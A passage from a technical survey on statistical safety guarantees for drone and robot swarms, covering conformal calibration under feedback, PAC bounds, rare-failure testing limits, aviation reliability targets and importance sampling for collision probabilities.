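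A bigger limitation is that the guarantee does not bound the probability of a miss in the next mission. The method adjusts its ranges after each observation so that the share of misses approaches the target over a long sequence of predictions. On 100 scenes of recorded traffic, the tubes contained all three neighbors 96% to 98.5% of the time, depending on how far ahead they predicted. The average area of a set grew from 39 square meters at half a second ahead to 3,713 at three seconds. In a planning test on 200 other scenes, the vehicle had no collisions, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded motions and could not react to it.

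*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) accounts for a change of policy. It reuses trajectories flown under the old policy and gives more weight to those that the new policy makes more likely. The weights are well defined if, for instance, the old policy gives every action some chance in every state. A deterministic network doesn't meet this condition, because it always returns the same action for the same input.

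### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calibrate the margin in rounds, starting from zero. In each round, the vehicles drive a batch of missions with the current margin. The procedure then computes a new conformal threshold from those missions and moves the margin most of the way toward it. It stops when the new threshold is close to the margin in use. At such a fixed point, the missions used to compute the margin come from the same distribution as the missions that use it, so the ordinary conformal guarantee applies.

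Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if it is a contraction, which roughly means that changing the margin by 1 m changes the next threshold by less than 1 m. Suppose a margin of 1 m gives a threshold of 1 m, and each extra metre of margin lowers the threshold by 0.5 m. Starting from 0.9 m, the next margins are 1.05, 0.98 and 1.01 m, which approach 1 m. If each extra metre lowers the threshold by 1.2 m instead, the margins are 1.12, 0.86 and 1.17 m, and the swings keep growing. Moving the margin only part of the way to the new threshold in each round dampens the swings.

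In the experiments, vehicles start on a circle and have to cross it. Only one vehicle keeps a calibrated margin in the two-vehicle runs, but all three do in the three-vehicle runs. "Misses" in the table are predictions whose region did not contain the other vehicle. A mission succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collide.

| Vehicles and permitted misses | Method | Misses | Collisions | Success |
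|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 15% | No margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two, 15% | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, 15% | Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, 15% | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, 10% | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, 10% | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, 10% | Recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, 10% | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

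When the margin was calibrated only once, it was far too wide for two vehicles, and some missions ended in deadlock. For three vehicles, it was much too narrow, and misses were four times as frequent as permitted. Because the error can go in either direction, engineers cannot correct for the feedback by always widening or always narrowing the margin a little.

Repeated calibration brought the miss rates close to or below the target, but the three-vehicle result is fragile. When Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating without retraining the predictor, the margins began to swing again after the fourth round, and they conclude that this fixed point is unstable. The guarantee also holds only at convergence, and in the first round with retraining the three-vehicle miss rate was 71%. The miss rates count each vehicle and each prediction step separately, so the share of missions with at least one miss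 may be considerably higher than 7.1%.

### Carrying a guarantee over to the next margin

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee in every round, not just the last. They start from a margin known to be safe, usually a very wide one. After each round they compute a threshold q, then add an allowance for how much the scores could rise when the margin changes. They borrow this step from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which raises a threshold to cover a bounded disturbance of the data. The new margin has to satisfy

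r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r_old|

The constant κ is the sensitivity, a limit on how much a mission's score can change per meter of change in the margin. When q is below the old margin, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ)

In the quadcopter experiment, the first margin was 8 m, q was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.82 m. If q is above the old margin, the formula becomes (q − κ·r_old)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1.

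In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, coverage with the allowance stayed at the 90% target in every round, and the margin settled near 0.78 m. Recalibrating without the allowance made coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds.

The quadcopter experiment has one controlled vehicle and five others that fly with learned policies. The margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds, and the controlled vehicle made better progress toward its goal. But it had no collisions in any test flight with any of the four methods compared, including the simplest. According to the paper, the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions alongside agents like themselves, so changing the margin hardly changed their behavior. The convergence proof requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not cover this experiment.

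The joint guarantee also has a gap. The paper calibrates a 90% threshold for each of the five neighbors and uses the largest to make safety hold for all five at once. However, this threshold may not cover all five errors together in 90% of missions. If each neighbor's error exceeds 1 m in a different 10% of missions, all five thresholds are about 1 m, but half of all missions contain an error above that. Scoring each mission by its largest error over all five neighbors and calibrating one threshold on those scores would close the gap without extra work. Measured coverage stayed above 90%, so the gap probably did little harm here.

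Each round's guarantee also has its own β of 0.05. Over 20 rounds these add up to 1, so the union bound gives no assurance that all the rounds were valid. Using a smaller β in later rounds would solve this.

Finding κ is the hardest part. In their 2026 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from limits on how fast the system and controller respond to changes, and the resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of the mission. If the difference between two flights can grow by 10% per second, it can grow 300-fold in a 60-second mission. Engineers can estimate κ from data instead, but this adds another chance of error. The researchers test the method on a single vehicle in a maze with 17 obstacles, again with a target of 90%. Coverage was 66.8% after calibrating once, 87.2% after recalibrating without an allowance and 99.8% after recalibrating with one. The vehicle hit no obstacles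 under any of these methods, so the margin can fail to cover the model's error without causing a collision.

### Scoring whole teams of robots

Cherenson and Panagou apply the allowance to cooperating teams with several classes of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones. Each robot's score is its largest error during the mission. Each class then gets one score per mission, which leaves out the permitted number of violators. From M missions, the method picks a threshold q_c for every class c with a PAC guarantee. With 300 missions and both ε and β at 0.1, this is the 278th smallest score, compared with the 271st under the marginal rule. The new margins must satisfy, for every class,

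r_c ≥ q_c + κ_c·(distance between the new and old margins)

The distance involves all the classes together, because a wider margin for the drones also changes how the ground vehicles move. If no margins satisfy the rule, the robots return to the starting margins, which must be known to be safe. The robots can do all this without a central computer by exchanging messages with their neighbors. The threshold they compute is never too low, no matter how early they stop.

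In the first of three simulated experiments, six drones share a load, three with light lifting capacity and three with heavy. The margin covers the difference between the force a drone commands and the force it produces. The team ran five rounds of 500 missions, with ε = 0.1 for each class, β = 0.05 and no permitted violators. The margin fell from 1.5 to 0.159 newtons for the light drones, with 99.93% coverage, and from 1.5 to 1.481 newtons for the heavy ones, with 96.11% coverage. Flying with margins rather than without them reduced the average of the largest position errors from 10.5 to 7.7 cm.

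In the second experiment, 24 robots work in four separate teams, each with three ground vehicles and three drones that hold a circular formation while passing six obstacles. The margin covers errors in the predicted acceleration. One ground vehicle per team may violate its bound, but no drone may. After each of ten rounds of 300 missions, the method lowered the margins while coverage stayed above 90% for both ground vehicles and drones. Without the allowance, coverage fell below the target, and more robots hit obstacles. Calibrating each robot separately, without accounting for changes in the others' margins, left the drones' coverage below the target after the fifth round.

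In the third experiment, four separate teams of five ground vehicles and five drones each track a moving target. The margin enlarges each robot's estimated region for the target's location, and one robot per class may be wrong. Coverage again stayed above 90% for both classes as the regions shrank, while with separate calibration it briefly fell below the target coverage for the ground vehicles.

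These results depend on the sensitivity constants:

| Experiment | κ for each class | Source of κ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared load | 0.106 light, 0.324 heavy | derived from the equations of motion |
| Formation | 9.4 ground, 10.3 drones | stated without a derivation |
| Target tracking | 1.6 ground, 11.6 drones | stated without a derivation |

In the shared-load experiment, the same missions were also simulated under pairs of different margins, and every measured sensitivity was below the derived limit. In the other two experiments, the guarantee for each new margin is only as reliable as the stated constants.

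Constants this large also slow the method and can force a restart. With κ near 10, a margin can move less than a tenth of the way toward q_c in one round, so ten rounds close only about 60% of the gap if q_c stays fixed. If κ_c is above 1 and q_c exceeds the current margin, no new margin satisfies the rule, and the robots have to return to the starting margins.

The experiments also don't closely resemble a swarm of crossing drones. The 24 formation robots never interact across teams, so the largest interacting group in any of the three experiments has ten members. The safety filter in the formation task keeps robots away from obstacles but not from each other. Since ε is 0.1 for each of two classes, the union bound guarantees only that both classes meet their requirements in at least 80% of missions.

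| Method | When the guarantee holds | What it requires | Largest interacting group tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binny and Dixit | once the margin has settled | a contraction | 3 vehicles |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) | in every round | a valid κ and a safe starting margin | 6 quadcopters |
| Cherenson and Panagou | in every round | a valid κ for each class, safe starting margins and a fixed team size | 10 robots |

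For a swarm in a simulator, engineers can deal with the feedback more simply by choosing a margin with any of these methods, building it into the policy and validating the result on fresh missions, as they would after any other policy change. This requires neither a sensitivity constant nor a fixed point. The allowance is worthwhile when the missions are real flights, because engineers then need a guarantee for the new margin before flying with it.

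## What the uncovered share of missions can contain

Suppose engineers have shown that at least 99.9% of a 20-drone swarm's missions stay in a set without collisions. The remaining missions, at most 0.1%, could be flights of all kinds in which drones only graze rotors, or they could all start in one particular formation and end with the loss of every drone. The guarantee holds in both cases because ε, here 0.1%, limits only how often a mission leaves the set.

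### Failures over many missions

If missions fail independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N missions is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.001, this is 9.5% for 100 missions, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. A thousand of the 60-second crossings take less than 17 hours of flying.

Engineers can also start from the number of missions they intend to fly, N. To keep the chance of any failure across those missions below 1%, p must be no higher than about 0.01/N. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at β = 0.05 takes about 298 simulated missions without a failure for every mission flown. If they accept a 50% chance of at least one failure, the ratio falls to about 4.3.

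Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate in advance. For this observer, a system that has run without failure for a time t₀ has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running without failure for a further time t. A clean record therefore gives only a 50% chance of another equally long. For the swarm, 2,995 clean missions give about a 75% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. The PAC bound supports only 37%, because it allows for p as high as 0.001.

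Real missions often share the same weather, so their failures cluster. Suppose an operator flies 100 missions a day, and on one day in 1,000 the wind makes every mission fail. The failure rate is still 0.001, and 1,000 missions still bring one failure on average. But the chance of any failure during the ten days it takes to fly them is now only about 1%, and on a bad day all 100 missions fail unless the operator stops flying after the first failure.

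### How bad a failure can be

A mission in which the swarm leaves the reachable set counts as one violation, however many drones are lost. If no drone is lost while the swarm stays inside the set, a violation probability of 0.001 limits the average loss for a swarm of 20 to 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 drones per mission. If every failure is a collision that destroys two drones, the limit falls to 0.002.

Recording how many drones each mission loses gives a better bound on the expected loss. Say that eight of 3,000 simulated missions lose two drones each, and none loses more. With half of β = 0.05 for each of two exact binomial bounds, the chance of any loss is at most 0.0053 and the chance of losing three or more drones is at most 0.0012. Counting two drones for any loss and 18 more for a severe one, the average loss is at most

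2 × 0.0053 + 18 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.033 drones per mission

Multiplying the chance of any loss by 20 would have given 0.096. Two-thirds of the better figure still comes from severe accidents that never happened in the simulation.

Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that Angelopoulos and colleagues include in their textbook, sets a tube's width to limit an expected loss instead of a probability. The loss must never increase as the tube widens, which is true of the number of drones that leave their tubes. Engineers choose the narrowest tube for which

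(total loss in the M calibration missions + largest possible loss) / (M + 1) ≤ target

Because the new mission's outcome is unknown, the method assigns it the largest possible loss. With 20 drones and a target of 0.01 drones per mission, the method needs at least 1,999 calibration missions. Its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, like marginal coverage.

An expected loss can also be the same whether losses are small and frequent or rare and catastrophic. A swarm that loses one drone in every 1,000 missions has the same average loss as a swarm that loses all 20 in one mission out of 20,000. Tail-risk measures are meant to separate such cases. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average loss in a chosen worst share of missions. It separates these two swarms only if that share is below 0.1%. In the worst 0.1% of missions, both lose one drone on average. In the worst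 0.05%, the first still loses one on average and the second loses two. In the worst 0.005%, the second loses 20.

The tail therefore has to be about as rare as the catastrophe, and the rarer the tail, the more missions it takes to bound it. After 3,000 clean missions, a total loss could still have a probability of 0.001, so the bound on losses in the worst 0.1% of missions is all 20 drones. Measures of severity help engineers decide which failures to work on first, but they cannot make up for missing data.

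### Starts that nearly always fail

Coverage is an average over everything the sampling law varies. If a condition holds in a share w of missions, the failure rate under that condition can be as high as ε/w. With ε = 0.001, a formation that occurs in 1% of missions could fail one time in ten, and a formation that occurs in 0.1% could fail every time. This becomes a serious problem if a customer orders that formation every evening, or if an opponent can steer the swarm into it.

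It would be better to have a guarantee for every start. Write X for the start and Y for something measured in the mission, such as how far north a given drone ends up. A method with conditional coverage would return an interval C(X) such that, for almost every start x and every possible distribution of missions,

P( Y is in C(X), given X = x ) ≥ 1 − ε

When starts vary continuously, no useful method can give a distribution-free guarantee of 1 − ε coverage at every start. Any method that does so returns intervals of infinite expected length, a result that *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that at every start the interval is infinite with probability at least 1 − ε. A method could provide the same coverage without using the data, by returning the whole space with probability 1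 − ε and an empty set otherwise.

The proof compares the real swarm with a second one that behaves the same way, except that with a tiny probability η a mission starts exactly at x and ends at y. Here x can be any start and y any outcome, even a drone ending up 1,000 km to the north. For the second swarm, the method's interval at x must include y as often as the guarantee requires. But the special start appears in M missions with probability at most M·η, so the two swarms nearly always produce the same data. The interval must therefore include y almost as often for the real swarm. Since η can be as small as we like and y can be any outcome, the real swarm's interval at x must include every possible outcome as often as the guarantee requires.

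The result applies to both well-behaved and erratic swarms, because the method cannot distinguish them from data alone. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results beyond prediction intervals, for the conditional mean and median, so the same difficulty applies to bounding the average loss from each individual start.

Engineers can still obtain guarantees for groups of starts if they define the groups in advance, for instance by combining three wind strengths with four formations, and calibrate or test each group separately. For ε = 0.001, conformal calibration takes at least 999 missions per group. A PAC guarantee for all 12 groups at once, with β = 0.05 divided among them, takes about 5,480 clean missions per group, or 65,700 in total. The team should draw these missions within each group, because sampling from the overall law would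 take about 100 draws for each mission in a group that makes up 1% of missions.

Groups can also depend on what happens during the mission, such as whether a motor fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the general method Mondrian conformal prediction. But the guarantee within each group is still an average over the missions in that group. Splitting the range of every starting variable in half would again give about 10^36 groups, so engineers have to know in advance which few distinctions matter.

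A cruder method, which works even for conditions that nobody thought of, is to bound the overall violation probability by ε·w. The violation probability is then at most ε under every condition that holds in at least a share w of missions. For w = 1% and ε = 0.001, the overall bound has to be one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 missions without a violation at β = 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that little improvement is possible without further assumptions. When starting states are continuously distributed, any method that gives this guarantee needs intervals that are on average nearly as wide as the narrowest ones with overall coverage of 1 − ε·w.

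### Small probability, large distance

A set that misses 0.1% of the probability can be wrong by hundreds of meters. If a drone gets lost in one mission out of 10,000 and ends up 300 m from the others, a set that leaves out this outcome can still satisfy ε = 0.001. Liu and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set. They calculate how many sampled endpoints are needed to bring this distance below a chosen value r.

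Their theorems concern a system that follows x′ = F(x) for a time T from a random start, under four assumptions:

- The starting region is bounded and open, with the same volume as a ball of radius R in d dimensions.
- A ball of some fixed radius r₀ can touch every part of the region's boundary from the inside, which rules out thin spikes.
- F has a Lipschitz constant L, so two paths can move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT).
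- The sampling density is everywhere at least a share ρ of what a uniform law would give.

For an r that is not too large compared with e^(LT)·r₀, a set that contains all the sampled endpoints comes within r of every reachable state, with probability at least 1 − β, if

M ≥ (1/ρ)·(4e^(LT)·R/r)^d·[ d·ln(8e^(LT)·R/r) + ln(1/β) ]

This theorem covers only one direction of the error, since the estimated set might still extend far beyond the true one. The second theorem gives a lower bound that no method can avoid. If

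M < ½·(e^(LT)·R/(2r))^d·ln(1/(2β))

then, whatever method engineers use, the class contains a system for which the Hausdorff distance exceeds r with probability greater than β. This bound also requires R to be at least four times r₀. In both formulas, the number of samples grows like (e^(LT)/r)^d.

The table uses LT = 1, R/r = 10, β = 0.05 and a uniform sampling law.

| | One drone (d = 6) | 20 drones (d = 120) |
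|---|---|---|
| Samples needed in the worst case | at least 7.3 million | at least 10^136 |
| Samples that are enough to come within r of every reachable state | 6 × 10^13 | 10^247 |
| Probability that any region of radius r around a reachable state is sure to contain | 4 × 10^−11 | 10^−208 |

The last row explains the other two. If ε is below the probability in that row, the set cannot miss an entire region of radius r, so the bound on probability implies a bound on distance. An ε of 0.001 is far too large for this, even for one drone.

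LT = 1 is also a mild assumption, since it lets the distance between paths grow by a factor of only 2.7. If that distance can grow by 10% per second for 60 seconds, the factor is about 300, and the lower bound for a single drone rises from 7.3 million to about 10^19.

These are worst cases over a class of systems. To prove the lower bound, Liu and colleagues construct two systems whose reachable sets are more than 2r apart but whose samples look almost alike. The reachable set of a particular swarm may be much easier to estimate. If the 20 drones ignored one another and started independently, the joint set would be a product of 20 six-dimensional sets, which engineers could estimate separately. If the policy pulls neighboring paths together, a property called contraction, e^(LT) greatly overstates how far they spread. The paper names contraction and energy conservation as structure that future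 methods might use. Its theorems treat only the starting state as random, so they do not directly cover gusts that change during the flight.

In experiments with a simulated robot arm, adding samples reduced the error more slowly when the arm had more joints. The paper's fitted slopes imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. A search that steers new samples toward informative starts reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound does not apply to such a search, because its samples are not independent, but the number of samples needed still rises with dimension.

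### Turning a probability into certainty

Engineers can avoid estimating a 120-dimensional set by recording one number per mission, such as the smallest distance between any two drones. But to guarantee a bound on that number for every starting state, they still have to rule out a bad region anywhere in a 120-dimensional space.

Knowing a limit L on how fast the safety margin changes between starts does little to bound the violation. In the example from Dietrich and colleagues, with starts drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 and ε = 0.001, the bad starts can fill a smaller ball in which the violation peaks at 0.94·L.

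Dietrich and colleagues find that removing ε alone, which means keeping β but demanding that no start fails, takes essentially as many simulations as removing both probabilities. A team that knows L can remove both by placing its starts on a regular grid instead of drawing them at random, because the largest gap between grid points then limits how much worse the margin can be anywhere else. The number of simulations this requires again grows like (L/γ)^d, where γ is the error the team can accept.

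The exponent is much less of an obstacle in low dimensions. Suppose a team has six starting variables and wants to rule out any hidden peak above L/10. An ε of one in 64 million is enough, even at the edge of the starting region, where part of the small bad ball may lie outside the region. Reaching that ε at β = 0.05 takes about 190 million clean missions, which is feasible with a fast simulator. For 120 variables, the same calculation gives an ε of one in 20^120.

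Known structure helps for the same reason, as it did with the sound enclosures for a platoon. Crossing drones lack such structure, so the practical choice for them is usually between a probabilistic guarantee and no guarantee.

### How far the bounds are from aviation's targets

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil transport airplanes is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, which Littlewood and Strigini take from a US Federal Aviation Administration circular. They note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft contains many systems that could cause one.

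The sampling methods in the examples above reached far weaker bounds. Dietrich and colleagues obtained an ε of 0.019 for a quadrotor, while Lin and Bansal's strictest safe region for three vehicles had a bound of 0.00001. A bound of 0.00001 on a 60-second mission would amount to 0.0006 failures per hour, which is 600,000 times the aviation figure.

The table shows how many clean 60-second missions each of several targets requires at β = 0.05, if the risk is the same in every minute of flight.

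| Target | Failure probability per mission | Clean missions | Simulated flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one failure per 1,000 missions | 10^−3 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| At most a 1% chance of any failure in 10,000 missions | 10^−6 | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 10^−7 failures per hour | 1.7 × 10^−9 | 1.8 billion | 3,400 years |
| 10^−9 failures per hour | 1.7 × 10^−11 | 180 billion | 340,000 years |

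A swarm of small drones over empty fields hardly needs to be as safe as an airliner, but a light show above a crowd needs a stricter standard. As the second row shows, even a modest target for a busy operator requires millions of missions. Methods that concentrate simulation on dangerous situations can reduce this number, but they require further assumptions.

### The case against testing alone

Software engineers faced these numbers long before neural networks controlled drones. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that may fail with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. It would fail on average once every 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years. A team testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

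They then ask whether a program's record of improvement could shorten the wait. As programmers removed six bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. If a line fitted to the logarithms of these figures continued to hold, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Engineers who retrain a policy after each failure would face the same problem, since every repair makes the next failure harder to find.

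Littlewood and Strigini report a similar slowdown in a command and control system, where almost 12 times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. An attempted repair can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing would reveal.

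Redundancy would offer a way around this if the versions of a program failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish that they do. If three independent versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two fail together, the system fails on about 3 inputs in 10^12. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a team that assumed independence would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

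Experiments support the warning. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones.

Twenty drones that carry copies of one policy are a worse case, because they share all its flaws. An emergency system that takes over when two drones get too close would be better, but it may well struggle in the same dense traffic where the policy fails. If each fails in one mission out of 1,000, both would fail together in one mission out of a million if their failures were independent, but without independence the only safe bound on joint failure is one in 1,000. Engineers should therefore test the policy and the emergency system together.

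### Faster simulation and other replies

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to meet their target. They regard this as irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs per second. But the limit on testing is the ratio of simulated time to computing time, which has changed a great deal since 1993. A simulator that runs the crossing 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 machines would simulate the 340,000 years in the table in about four months.

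In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, but add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software and the program that judges the results can be trusted. For the swarm, the program that judges the results is the collision check, which would miss most head-on encounters if it looked only at the decision steps. In their 1993 paper, they recommend accounting for such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever one of the assumptions is false. If engineers see a one in 1,000 chance that the collision check is wrong, they then cannot claim a failure probability below 0.001, even after 180 billion clean missions.

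In the retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini also say they never proposed a fixed limit beyond which nobody could validate software. Other authors had often cited the original paper for such a limit, typically a failure probability of 10^−4 or 10^−5. The reliability a team can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system have little in common with air traffic control software.

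Some practitioners argue instead that if no one can demonstrate 10^−9, regulators should require good development practice and leave out the number. Aviation's software guidance explicitly left it out because the available estimates did not deserve enough confidence, and the 10^−9 requirement itself excluded software faults. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 takes a middle position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, although it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

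Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable result and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They see a benefit in the probabilistic approach because it sometimes shows how little reason there is for confidence. This seems right for swarms too. A bound of 0.001 may be disappointing, but an operator planning 10,000 flights can use it to calculate that they should expect up to ten failures, which they couldn't do with a list of good practices.

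### Asking less of the policy

Another response is to design the system so that the policy does not need extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability required. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend keeping the number of interacting components low and their joint failures simple enough to model. Twenty drones that all react to one another are far from meeting either recommendation, but operators could divide them among separate blocks of air, or stagger the crossings so that only a few drones meet at a time.

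A simple backup can also supply a different kind of evidence, the probability that it contains no fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini call this the probability of perfection and distinguish it from the probability that a system fails on a given occasion. Suppose the policy needs the backup in one mission out of 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup prevents a collision every time. Even if a faulty backup never works, the chance of a collision is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This calculation requires only that the doubts about the policy and the backup be unrelated, so the two need not fail independently during flight.

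A perfect backup would have to keep any number of drones apart, starting from any situation the policy might leave them in, despite gusts and limited thrust. A rule such as "stop and hover" is simple enough to analyze, but it has to take effect early enough for the drones to brake. If two drones fly toward each other at 5 m/s each and can slow down at 5 m/s², they cover a total of 5 m before they stop, so the backup has to take over while they are at least 5.5 m apart to leave a gap of 0.5 m.

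## Estimating the probability of rare collisions

The zero-failure rule needs three million clean missions, at β = 0.05, to limit the collision probability of the 20 crossing drones to one in a million. If the true probability is close to that limit, the team will usually see a few collisions and have to estimate the probability from them. For M independent missions and a true probability p, the standard error of the observed share of collisions, relative to p, is

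√( (1 − p) / (M·p) )

At p = 10^−6, a million missions give a relative error of 100%, and 37% of such batches contain no collisions. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 million missions, or 190 years of simulated flight. A fast simulator running on many machines can complete that many, but many simulators are much slower. For the same relative error, a probability ten times smaller requires ten times as many missions. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that measuring a probability of 10^−9 takes billions of simulated encounters.

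Nearly all simulated missions end without a collision. Importance sampling changes the sampling law so that collisions happen more often, then corrects the estimate for the change. Splitting keeps the original law but restarts many copies of the runs that came close to a collision. Both methods estimate the probability of a collision in the simulator, which may be least accurate in the extreme missions where collisions occur.

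### Importance sampling

Let x stand for all the random numbers in a mission, such as starting positions and gusts. Write g(x) for their density under the sampling law and h(x) for their density under a more dangerous law, called the proposal. Let c(x) be 1 if the mission has a collision and 0 otherwise. Then

p = ∫ c(x)·g(x) dx = ∫ c(x)·[g(x)/h(x)]·h(x) dx

The second integral is an average over missions drawn from h, so engineers can estimate it by

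p̂ = (1/M)·Σ c(x_i)·w(x_i), where w(x) = g(x)/h(x)

The ratio w is the importance weight. If the proposal makes a mission 1,000 times more likely, a collision in that mission counts as one thousandth of a collision. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, require only that the proposal be able to produce every kind of mission that can end in failure. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions.

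Suppose a strong crosswind occurs in one mission out of 10,000, and 1% of windy missions end in a collision, so the collision probability p is one in a million. The team simulates the crosswind in half of its missions, which gives windy missions a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 10,000 simulated missions, about 5,000 are windy and about 50 of those end in a collision. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000 = 10^−6, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain simulation would need 50 million missions to reach the same relative error.

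An ideal proposal distribution would draw only missions that end in a collision, in proportion to their original density. Every weight would then equal the collision probability p, so a single mission would give p exactly. Since constructing this distribution requires knowing p, practical methods try to approximate the ideal proposal.

### How a wrong estimate can look precise

Now suppose the drones can also collide in calm air, because the policy handles one starting formation badly, and this happens in nine missions out of a million. The true collision probability is then ten in a million. With only 5,000 calm missions, there is a 96% chance of seeing no such collision. In that case, the team reports one in a million, a tenth of the true value, with an error of 14%. In the other 4% of cases, a single calm collision with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. The estimator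 is still unbiased, but only because these occasional large overestimates balance the usual underestimate.

Practitioners often compute an estimate's variance from the same weighted missions and stop sampling once it is small. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that this test is unreliable. For any tolerance, the computed variance is likely to fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be exponentially larger.

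The weights vary more in high dimensions, because each weight is a product with one factor for every random number whose distribution the proposal changes. Simulating gusts in three directions over 100 steps takes 300 random numbers for one drone and 6,000 for twenty. Suppose these are independent normal variables and the proposal shifts each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. A typical weight then lies within a factor of 6 of the median for one drone, and within a factor of about 2,300 for twenty. Unless the shift closely matches what causes the collisions, a few missions with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Engineers can avoid this by shifting only the few gusts that matter, but they have to know which ones those are.

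Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. These models produce text as a long series of random choices, and small discrepancies at each step compound into highly variable weights.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal in rounds:

1. Simulate a batch of missions, at first from the original law.
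2. Select a fixed share of them, such as the 20% that came closest to a collision.
3. Fit a new proposal to the selected missions, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat with the new proposal until enough missions end in a collision, then estimate p from weighted missions.

The method can miss a failure mode. If head-on approaches come closest to collision in the early rounds, the proposal distribution concentrates on them and rarely samples anything else.

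Kruse and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter jet that has to pull out of a dive despite drifting sensors. The simulation uses 202 random numbers, and the jet can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling. Plain simulation put the failure probability at 6.1 × 10^−4. With a mixture of ordinary Gaussian distributions as the proposal, the method found only stalls, and its estimate was about a thousandth of the correct value. Over 50 trials, the estimates varied by less than 0.05% of the true probability, so repeating the procedure did not reveal the error. This proposal even scored higher than the paper's own on a standard measure of how well samples cover the known failures.

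That alternative uses mixtures of Gaussians that vary freely in only a few directions, which makes them easier to fit. It found both stalls and ground collisions, but its estimates were still 49% too low on average and varied widely. On two artificial problems with 40 to 200 dimensions, its estimates came within 2.5% on average after 30,000 samples. Success on those problems does not guarantee success on an aircraft with a similar number of random inputs.

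*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that such underestimates can go unnoticed in any black-box system, and that neither the cross-entropy method nor adaptive splitting has an efficiency certificate. Its method first learns the set of failures, then centers the proposals on the most probable points in that set.

### A guarantee from weighted missions

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn a weighted estimate into a PAC bound. They draw each mission from a dangerous law s with probability λ and from the original law otherwise, so the proposal is

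h(x) = λ·s(x) + (1 − λ)·g(x)

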